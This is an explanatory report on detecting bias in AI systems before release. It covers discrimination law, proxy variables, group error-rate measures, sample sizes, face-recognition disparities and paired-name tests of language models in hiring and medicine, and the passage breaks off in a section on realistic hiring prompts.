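# Finding bias in AI systems before deployment with explanation methods and diverse user testing

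## What bias is, and what testing before release can observe

Bias testing is the search for systematic differences in how an AI system treats people of different race, sex, age or other personal attributes. Employers use AI systems to sort job applications, banks to price loans, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and governments to decide whose claims to check. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, in which a computer fits a formula to many past cases and uses it to make a prediction about each new one. Past cases reflect the habits and inequalities of the institutions that produced them, so a model can reproduce these without anyone intending it. Testing before release can help developers find such patterns before the system affects real applicants or patients. How much they find depends on what they can observe, which changes considerably between the first design and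 everyday use.

### A measured difference and an unfair one

In statistics, bias is an error that pushes results in one direction, unlike random error, which balances out on average. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start from this sense in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, and warn that it covers only part of the risk. In everyday speech, bias means unfairness. For testing, the useful definition of bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats people according to a personal attribute. A tester can measure this difference, but whether it is unfair is a judgement that measurement cannot settle.

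*The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) describes software that computes a model's accuracy and error rates for each demographic group and flags any difference too large to attribute to chance. A person who knows the field then decides whether the flagged difference matters in practice.

A difference in a system's output between groups may or may not be a problem. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match that figure, but people could still object that it entrenches a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag (2019) use this example in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* and add that Google changed its results to show more women. They also note that sex and race can help a doctor interpret symptoms, so a model that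 gave every group the same predictions might serve patients badly.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, called protected attributes. In US employment law, these include race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Britain's Equality Act lists nine, including age and disability. Low income is usually not protected, though a model may well infer it.

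Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, such as refusing to recruit people of a certain skin colour. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group. American lawyers call the first "disparate treatment" and the second "disparate impact".

The classic case of a neutral rule is Griggs v. Duke Power, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and minimum scores on two written tests for any job outside its lowest-paying department. The rule did not mention race, but 58% of white people passed the tests and 6% of Black people did, according to Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook, who worked for two makers of hiring software. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men had a high school diploma, compared with 12% of Black men.

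A Dutch case shows the same thing in software. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants scored students for the risk that they were wrongly claiming to live away from their parents. The score came from a short list of rules, not machine learning, and used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background, that this went unnoticed for over ten years, and that the agency scored more than 350,000 students in that time. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

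The kind of discrimination a tester finds matters a great deal in court. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that under EU law an organisation cannot justify direct discrimination outside a few narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination depends on the effect, regardless of intention, but an organisation can defend it by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American employers have a similar defence. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), by Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, an employer may show that a selection procedure is valid and necessary for the business, and still lose if the other side can point to a less harmful procedure that would have cost little more. A measured gap between groups can therefore support a legal claim but doesn't settle it.

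### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Suppose a bank removes race from its loan applications and trains a model on the remaining fields, which include the applicant's high school. In a city with racially segregated schools, the school indicates an applicant's race nearly as well as the deleted field did, and a model that gives some schools a low score gives many Black applicants a low score. The school is a proxy, meaning an input that carries information about a protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives this example.

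Computer scientists call the bank's approach "fairness through unawareness". In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) tested how well it works on real mortgage applications from the Boston area. She removed one protected attribute at a time and tried to predict it from the other inputs. She scored the predictions by "area under the curve", which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The score was 0.84 for whether a borrower was older than the local median and 0.9 for marital status. The inputs were mostly ordinary lending data, and Gillis expects that a lender with shopping or payment records could predict protected attributes even better.

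Deleting the proxies too can still leave a gap between groups. Gillis built a hypothetical lender on the same data, with simulated defaults, and removed race along with the ten inputs most closely correlated with it. The gap between the typical predicted risk of white and non-white borrowers shrank but did not close, and it shrank partly because the model had less information to tell any two borrowers apart. Inputs that each reveal little about race can reveal a lot in combination. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls a single feature that points to the protected attribute a simple proxy, and a set of features that together point to it a complex proxy.

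The Dutch grant score seems to have relied on a complex proxy for origin. Holstege and colleagues used software to group the students of 2014 by the agency's three inputs and its risk verdicts, with no data on origin. In the group marked high risk most often, 50% of students had that mark, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In the group marked least often, the figures were 3% and 10%.

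Deleting a proxy can also remove useful information. A postcode is a common proxy for race, but it also reflects local house prices, and usually nobody can separate the two kinds of information. Deletion can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis gives a simulated case in which minority applicants for loans are as able as anyone else but face discrimination in college admissions. A model without race treats the lack of a degree as the same sign of risk for everyone, so it overstates the minority applicants' risk. When the model includes race, it can weigh the degree differently for each group, which brings the groups' predicted risks closer together. Gillis claims only that it is hard to know beforehand whether including race will help.

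A company could deliberately choose a proxy to hide discrimination. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) says accidental cases are probably more common, and courts would usually class them as indirect discrimination. If a proxy matches the attribute exactly, the case may count as direct discrimination. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites the standard British example, pregnancy.

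### Where bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers who try to fix biased models by collecting more data on women. The first has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves when she adds more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it still rates women low after he adds more data. His model learned from ratings that people had given to earlier candidates, and the added ratings reflected the same prejudice.

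The smile detector had a problem with its training data, the past cases from which a model learns. Models usually make worse predictions for groups with too few examples in the training data. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it did worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India.

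The hiring model had a flawed label, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are often stand-ins for something harder to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial model that picked patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict health spending. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Fixing this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

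Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which a prediction becomes a decision, and that choice can change the gap between groups even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model scores 100 men and 100 women. Sixty men and fifty women score above 0.5, and twenty men and five women score above 0.8. Women pass at five-sixths of the men's rate with a threshold of 0.5, but at a quarter of it with a threshold of 0.8.

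Finally, bias can come from the setting in which a model is used. Data from Boston may not describe Indianapolis, or even Boston thirty years later. People also use models for tasks the models weren't built for. For example, some US courts have used scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

### What a tester can see at each stage

During development, the builders can see nearly everything about the model, including the training data, the choice of label, and the internals (the numbers and connections that turn an input into an output). Outsiders rarely can, so they have to rely on black-box testing, which means studying a system only through the inputs they give it and the outputs it returns. Often they can't do even that. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 19 sellers of automated hiring assessments in 2019, they had to work from the companies' websites because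 the models and data were private. Some sellers can't thoroughly audit their own products, because they buy face-analysis software from another company. Even with full access, it can be hard or impossible to tell whether a large neural network has picked up a proxy.

The next stage is the held-out test. Developers set aside part of their data before training and use it at the end to estimate how the finished model will do on new cases. The tester has the inputs, outputs and recorded labels, and can compare groups if the data show who belongs to which group. The data often lack this information. The EU's data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health, although the EU's AI Act may allow an exception where bias detection strictly requires it.

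A held-out test also uses the same kind of label as the training data, so it can miss bias in the label itself. A model trained to predict health spending can score well on such a test and still be biased as a measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found this bias by comparing the model's scores with signs of actual illness. Many people also have no recorded outcome to test against, because a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed. The auditors of the Dutch grant score had data on 298,882 students but true outcomes for only 3,179 of them, about 1%.

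In a pilot, an organisation runs the system on real cases for a limited time or in a limited area, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model. The tester can see current applicants instead of past ones, and can also see what staff do with the output. A caseworker may follow a score, ignore it, or interpret it in a way the developers didn't intend. The tester also begins to see real outcomes, though slowly and in small numbers.

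After release, there are many cases to examine, but somebody has to collect and compare them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes how hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Nobody had noticed this failure of accuracy because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, and a single case does not show a pattern across a population. Bias can go unnoticed for the same reason.

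### Four kinds of test, and how to judge them

Developers have four main ways to look for bias before release. They can compare results between groups, such as the shares of men and women a model recommends for interview. They can run a paired test, which changes one attribute in an input, such as the name on a CV, and compares the two answers. They can use an explanation method, which reports the features, examples or concepts an output depended on, and check whether these include a protected attribute or a likely proxy for one. Or they can ask people of varied backgrounds to try the system and report harmful behaviour, which the testers sometimes deliberately provoke.

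A test's value depends on whether it reveals bias that exists, whether it raises false alarms, and whether its results still hold once the system is in use.

Tests can miss large differences in performance between groups. Commercial face-analysis software performed far worse on darker-skinned women, yet they made up only 7.4% of the faces in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common sets of test pictures. A developer's software could misclassify nearly all of these faces and still get a good overall score.

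False alarms become more likely as a tester makes more comparisons. Law and colleagues' software computed ten measures for each group and flagged a difference if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With twenty groups, there would be 200 comparisons, so an unbiased model would get about ten flags. Holstege and colleagues addressed this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grew, and by checking each suspicious group on data not used to find it.

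Whether a verdict lasts is the hardest of the three to establish before release, because it depends on future people and decisions. Checking this requires a second measurement once the system is in use. Testers have made one for Amsterdam's welfare model and for a family of hiring models that had passed a bias test.

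## Comparing a model's results between groups

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 people, 90 from one group and 10 from another. The model is right about all 90 and wrong about all 10. Its overall accuracy of 90% hides its failure on the smaller group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use this example to explain why testers calculate results for each group separately. The practice is older than AI. The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to report clinical trial results by race, sex and age.

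### From test results to five measures

The developer begins with the held-out cases and records which group each person belongs to. Next, the developer decides which part of the system to test. A face-identification system, for instance, has to detect a face in a picture before it can identify anyone. If the test uses only pictures in which the software has detected a face, it leaves out everyone the detector missed. The developer then sets the threshold to the value the system will use in practice, runs the model, and sorts each group's cases by what the model predicted and what happened.

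In an invented example, a tax office has a model that flags returns for inspection, and the developer tests it on 1,000 past returns from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with a serious error | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, and had an error | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged, but had no error (false positive) | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, but had an error (miss) | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, and had no error | 860 | 720 |

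Five common measures of bias come from these counts.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 10% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 0.5 | 1 |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ everyone without an error | 4.4% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ everyone flagged | 40% | 40% |
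| False positive share | false positives ÷ everyone in the group | 4% | 8% |

An honest taxpayer in Group B is more than twice as likely to face an inspection as an honest taxpayer in Group A. However, 40% of flagged returns are clean in both groups, so a developer who looked only at the false discovery rate would report no gap.

The impact ratio is best known from hiring, where selection is a benefit and the four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* traces the rule to guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978 to help them focus on serious gaps. It has always been a rule of thumb, and US courts generally don't use it to decide whether a gap is large enough to need justifying.

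The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. If it hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and it passes, although the gap is 17 percentage points instead of half a point. Pooling applicants for different jobs can also change the result.

Developers can also build a model to pass this kind of comparison. Raghavan and Kim describe companies that compare selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to a gap, and rebuild the model, repeating these steps until the gap is small enough. They warn that a developer could also choose a cutoff at which the selection rates match, even though the model ranks one group well below the other. If recruiters then work down the list from the top, the lower-ranked group is still at a disadvantage.

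### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A group's base rate is the share of its people who really have the outcome the model predicts. In the tax example, the base rate is 10% in Group A and 20% in Group B. Even a perfect model would therefore have unequal selection rates, because it would flag people in Group B at twice the rate of people in Group A.

For an imperfect model there is a further conflict. Call the share of flagged cases that are correct the precision, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate, and call the share of real cases that the model fails to flag the miss rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these are always related as follows:

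false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The formula follows from counting flags. The base rate and the miss rate determine the number of correct flags, and the precision then determines the number of false flags. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. In the tax example, precision is 60% and the miss rate is 40% in both groups. The formula gives 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 4.4%, for Group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%, for Group B. Only the first term differs between the groups, and it depends only on the base rate.

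If the developer also requires a false positive rate of 4.4% for Group B, then precision, the miss rate or both must change. If precision stays at 60%, the model must miss 73% of Group B's errors instead of 40%. If the miss rate stays at 40%, precision must rise to 77%, so a flag would be more reliable for Group B than for Group A. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model is perfect in some respect, for example if it never raises a false flag.

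This arithmetic settled part of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from ProPublica's data and found that both sides were right about the numbers. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates had been equal, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended, which raises the last term of the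 formula. A stricter cutoff did not remove the gap.

The developer therefore has to choose which measure matters most, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model. One reasonable way to choose is to consider how each kind of error affects people. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) do this for hospital models in *KAISEN*. If a model predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, a missed patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time, so they would compare miss rates between groups. A false alarm can be much more serious when a model predicts death in hospital, because it may lead doctors to raise end-of-life choices with a family too early.

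### How many people a test needs

Any two groups will differ a little by chance. The usual check for a difference between two selection rates is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the observed gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate across both groups. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only 5% of the time.

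Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10, but both have an impact ratio of 0.67 and fail the four-fifths rule. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men. The z-statistic is 1.6 for the larger firm and 0.5 for the smaller one, so neither gap is statistically significant. A firm with the same rates and 1,000 applicants of each sex would have a z-statistic of 5.2, which is very strong evidence that the gap is not due to chance. With only 10 people per group, the z-test is rough, and Fisher's exact test, which courts have also used, is better.

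Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 40,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of 2.8. The gap is probably real but may be too small to matter.

Before running a test, the developer can work out how many people it needs. Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists, and testers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

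n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To distinguish selection rates of 50% and 40%, the developer needs 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Distinguishing 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 per group. If one group is much larger than the other, the smaller one can have fewer than 385 people but needs at least about 190.

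Comparisons of errors need even more data, because only some people count towards each rate. Roy and colleagues point out that a comparison of the share of real cases a model catches depends on the number of real cases in the smaller group, rather than its total size. In the tax example, only 100 of Group A's 1,000 returns have an error. The developer would need to test about 3,850 Group A returns to get 385 with an error.

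Dividing test data by several attributes at once quickly leaves few cases in each group. If a developer divides 5,000 test cases by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, the 40 combinations average 125 cases each, and the rarest may have only a handful. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a gap of 15 percentage points in a subgroup. Its test confirmed the gap in about 95% of runs when the subgroup had 120 members, but in only 9% when it had five.

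Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a model rejects 80% of all applicants, an unbiased model would reject all 13 members of a group with probability 0.8^13, or 5.5%, so even that result would not be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a way to calculate this limit for groups of different sizes. Developers often leave such groups out or merge them into a larger category, whose average can hide bias against them.

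A test that finds no significant gap is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports its power. Roy and colleagues note that the result looks the same whether the model is unbiased or the group was too small to reveal a gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group with no confirmed gap as unresolved, and publishing its size, the raw gap and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If the developer still suspects harm, the next step is to look at other evidence, such as the inputs the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

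### Many comparisons and missing group data

A developer who checks many groups on many measures, as the software of Law and colleagues does, will get some false alarms by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% standard by the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons, a gap counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.025% of the time. This prevents nearly all false alarms, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. Distinguishing 50% from 40% would now take about 990 people per group.

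The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Roy and colleagues use, is less strict. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 200 comparisons, the limit is 0.025% for the smallest, 0.05% for the next, and 0.25% for the tenth. The developer finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that comparison and every one ranked before it. On average, at most about 5% of the flags are false alarms, provided the comparisons are not related in certain ways.

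Another remedy is to make fewer comparisons. Barocas and colleagues distinguish an exploratory test, which looks widely for possible gaps, from a confirmatory test, which checks a few gaps chosen in advance and accounts for other explanations. They think most well-known tests of AI systems are exploratory. People may also ignore whatever the software doesn't flag. When Law and colleagues had 16 people review bias reports, participants often wanted to investigate measures the software had not flagged, but they tended to give these less attention when the software listed its findings.

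These comparisons require the developer to know who belongs to which group. If the data don't record this, the developer can ask volunteers, but volunteers may differ from the other people who will use the system. The developer can instead guess each person's group from something else, such as a name or country of birth, but wrong guesses make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, the groups are equally large, and the developer puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. The measured rates will be 48% and 42%. The measured gap is then six points instead of ten, and detecting it takes about 1,075 people per group instead of 385.

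### Face analysis and face recognition

The best-known comparison between groups concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) classified faces by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the faces in one existing test set, IJB-A, and 86.2% in another, Adience, and both sets had few darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a test set with a better balance of sex and skin type and tried three commercial products on it. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

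Testing by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Barocas and colleagues note that the products did worse on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people overall. They also report that follow-up research found the three companies had acted to reduce the gaps. One company later announced that it would stop developing face-based AI, and another that it would not sell face recognition to US police.

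NIST has run the most extensive tests of software that recognises who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their sex. Its 2019 study of demographic differences used 18.27 million images, and it has continued to test new software since. When the software compares two photographs, a false positive means that it matches two different people, and a false negative means that it fails to match two pictures of the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend strongly on picture quality, including how well dark skin is lit. False positives differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, and one possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from a group.

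These differences remain large in recent software. According to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a Federation of American Scientists report, the most accurate program as of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten best programs, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. False negatives varied much less.

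The most extreme ratios need some caution. Narrow groups have less data, and dividing one uncertain rate by another increases the uncertainty. NIST also uses country of birth as a proxy for race, and photographs from different countries may differ in camera, lighting or the accuracy of their name labels. FAS quotes the chief scientist of one face-recognition company as saying that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. But the report says that poor-quality pictures, such as surveillance footage, may make the gaps worse, and NIST's demographic tests do not cover these.

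Better accuracy does not necessarily close the gap between groups. If a program's error rates for two groups fall from 2% and 4% to 1% and 2%, the difference in percentage points halves, but one group's rate is still twice the other's. Since 2018, some leading companies have made their programs considerably less biased, while others have made no progress or made theirs more biased.

Small error rates also add up when software compares one face with a large collection. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a face-recognition specialist at NIST, gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. The software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of faces, so each visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, there would be about five false matches daily. If the rate for one group were 23 times as high,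 and both the visitors and the people on the list came from that group, there would be about 115.

British police have for years used facial recognition software to compare pictures of suspects with the custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they run about 25,000 searches a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that the National Physical Laboratory published a test of the software in December 2025. At one of the settings it tested, the false positive rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Testing by ethnicity alone would have hidden this difference, because it would have shown only the overall rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

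The Home Office said it had bought a new program with "no statistically significant" bias. That is more reassuring if the test included many people from each group. Measuring a gap also does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully pressed to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer possible suspects. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, had heard of the bias only a week before it responded in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

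### When the recorded outcome is biased

In a face-recognition test, two pictures either show the same person or they don't. Most predictions about people have no such clear answer, so a developer who compares error rates has to trust the recorded outcomes.

Comparing error rates between groups can miss serious bias, as with the US model that chose patients for extra care by predicting their health spending. Suppose the health system spends $10,000 a year on each white patient with five chronic illnesses and $8,000 on each Black patient with the same number. A model predicts both amounts exactly, and the hospital offers extra care to everyone above $9,000. Measured against spending, the model has no false positives or misses in either group, yet all of these white patients get extra care and none of the Black patients do. The bias appears in the error rates only if the developer checks the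 predictions against a measure of illness instead of spending, in which case the miss rate for these Black patients is 100%.

The real model behaved similarly, though less extremely. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so a test based on spending would have found little wrong. Yet correcting the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra-care places from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that an audit should examine who chose the target and why. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the gap may not apply elsewhere.

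Selection rates do not depend on recorded outcomes, so comparing them could have revealed that Black patients were getting few places. But a developer could have answered that Black patients had lower predicted needs, and the spending data would have seemed to support this. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) similarly concludes that equal accuracy across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world inequalities. It recommends that testers state their assumptions about what causes the differences in the data.

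The same problem could affect the invented tax example. Suppose past inspectors found every error in Group B's returns but only half of those in Group A's. The true base rate would then be 20% in both groups, and the apparent difference between them would come entirely from the inspectors. The table of results would not show this. The developer would have to find out how the inspections were done, or have someone recheck a random sample of returns from both groups.

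## Changing one attribute and comparing the answers

A comparison between groups can mislead if the recorded outcomes are wrong, and it can't easily separate bias from real differences between the groups. A paired test avoids both problems by comparing the decisions for two applicants who have the same qualifications and differ only in one detail, such as a name, so the tester doesn't need to know which decision was right.

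### From job applications to language models

Economists used the method on human employers first. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs, each with a distinctively white or Black name. CVs with white names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported on about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

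Testers can do the same with a language model, a system such as ChatGPT that writes a reply to a written request, or prompt. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a white name and the other a Black name. They gave the model one applicant at a time and asked it to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

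The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and seven of those results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs. In 910 of them, both applicants get the same answer. In 60, only the applicant with the white name gets an interview, and in 30, only the applicant with the Black name does. The selection rate is therefore 3 percentage points higher for the white applicants, since (60 − 30) / 1,000 = 3%.

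The 910 pairs with matching answers add nothing to the gap. If the names made no difference, the other 90 should split about evenly, like 90 coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction, and subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. The result is 29² ÷ 90, or about 9.3. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 9.3 or more about 0.2% of the time.

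Pairing makes a test much more powerful because it removes the variation in people's qualifications. If the tester had compared two separate groups of 1,000 applicants each, with selection rates of 50% and 47%, the z-statistic would have been only 1.3. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 4,350 people per group.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 953 flips favoured white names and 443 favoured Black names, which gives a χ² of 186 in McNemar's test. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job advertisement appeared in four pairs, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with each advertisement as a single observation. Their main conclusions did not change.

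Names can affect the answers even when the gap is zero. If there were 60 flips in each direction, the selection rates would be equal, but 12% of the pairs would still have received different answers. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) calls this symmetric instability, as opposed to directional bias, which favours one group. An applicant who loses an interview this way has a reasonable complaint, even if their group is no worse off overall.

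### Answers that change on their own

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the name. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, sometimes even at settings meant to prevent this. A tester should therefore run some prompts twice unchanged and use the share of answers that differ as a baseline. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite tests of six models on medical decisions in which this baseline ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

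A flip rate close to the baseline doesn't rule out bias, as *Instability Floors* (2026) points out. Suppose a model recommends an applicant in 50% of runs under one name and 60% under another. The answers to the two names will differ in 50% of pairs. If the tester runs each name twice to get a baseline, the answers will differ in 50% of pairs for the first name and 48% for the second. The flip rate is almost the same as the baseline, although the recommendation rates are 10 percentage points apart. The direction of the flips shows the gap, since 30% of pairs favour the second name and only 20% favour the first.

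Young and Matthews used paired tests to look for a well-known human bias, the undertreatment of pain in patients from ethnic minorities. In the larger of their two studies, they tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and any differences in the models' pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less certain, because the tests in the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. Depending on that choice, the same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

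### What a name signals

Testers usually change a name to learn about the effect of race or sex, but a name carries other information too. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that four models all identified the intended race of every name in a bias test. One model also associated 93% of the Black names with lower social status. Another never did, and none of the four made that association with a white name. Some models also rated the Black names as less familiar. If a model with these associations rejects more applicants with Black names, the cause could be race, class, unfamiliarity or a mixture.

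People make similar inferences. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research by Gaddis, which found that names common among the children of highly educated Black mothers seem less distinctively Black to readers. An association isn't proof of bias, since a model may link a surname with an elite university without favouring that surname. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) emphasises this distinction. Using many names for each group helps to separate the effect of the group from the effect of any single name, but it doesn't help if nearly all the names for one group suggest a lower class.

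According to *What's in a Name?* (2024), this kind of test measures the effect of names, not race itself, so a gap in the answers is better legal evidence of disparate impact than of disparate treatment.

Testers can signal race in other ways, and the choice can reverse the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and law to three models. They used a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement to indicate that the user was Black or white. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions. A tester who relied on one cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues about a third of the time for race, and nearly a quarter of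 the time for sex.

One reason is that some cues are weak. GPT-5.2 almost always recognised a user as Black from an explicit statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a first name, depending on the list of names. The figures for names are much lower than those in *AgentFairBench*, perhaps because the model could answer "unknown". Cues also change more than the user's apparent race. Dialect alters the grammar of the request, and an earlier conversation alters its length and topic. An explicit statement changes little else, but few people state their race on a CV, and the statement may make the model respond more cautiously than usual.

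### Hiring with simple and realistic prompts

The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the cue. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen real CVs from IT workers, adding names that suggested the candidate's race and sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found.

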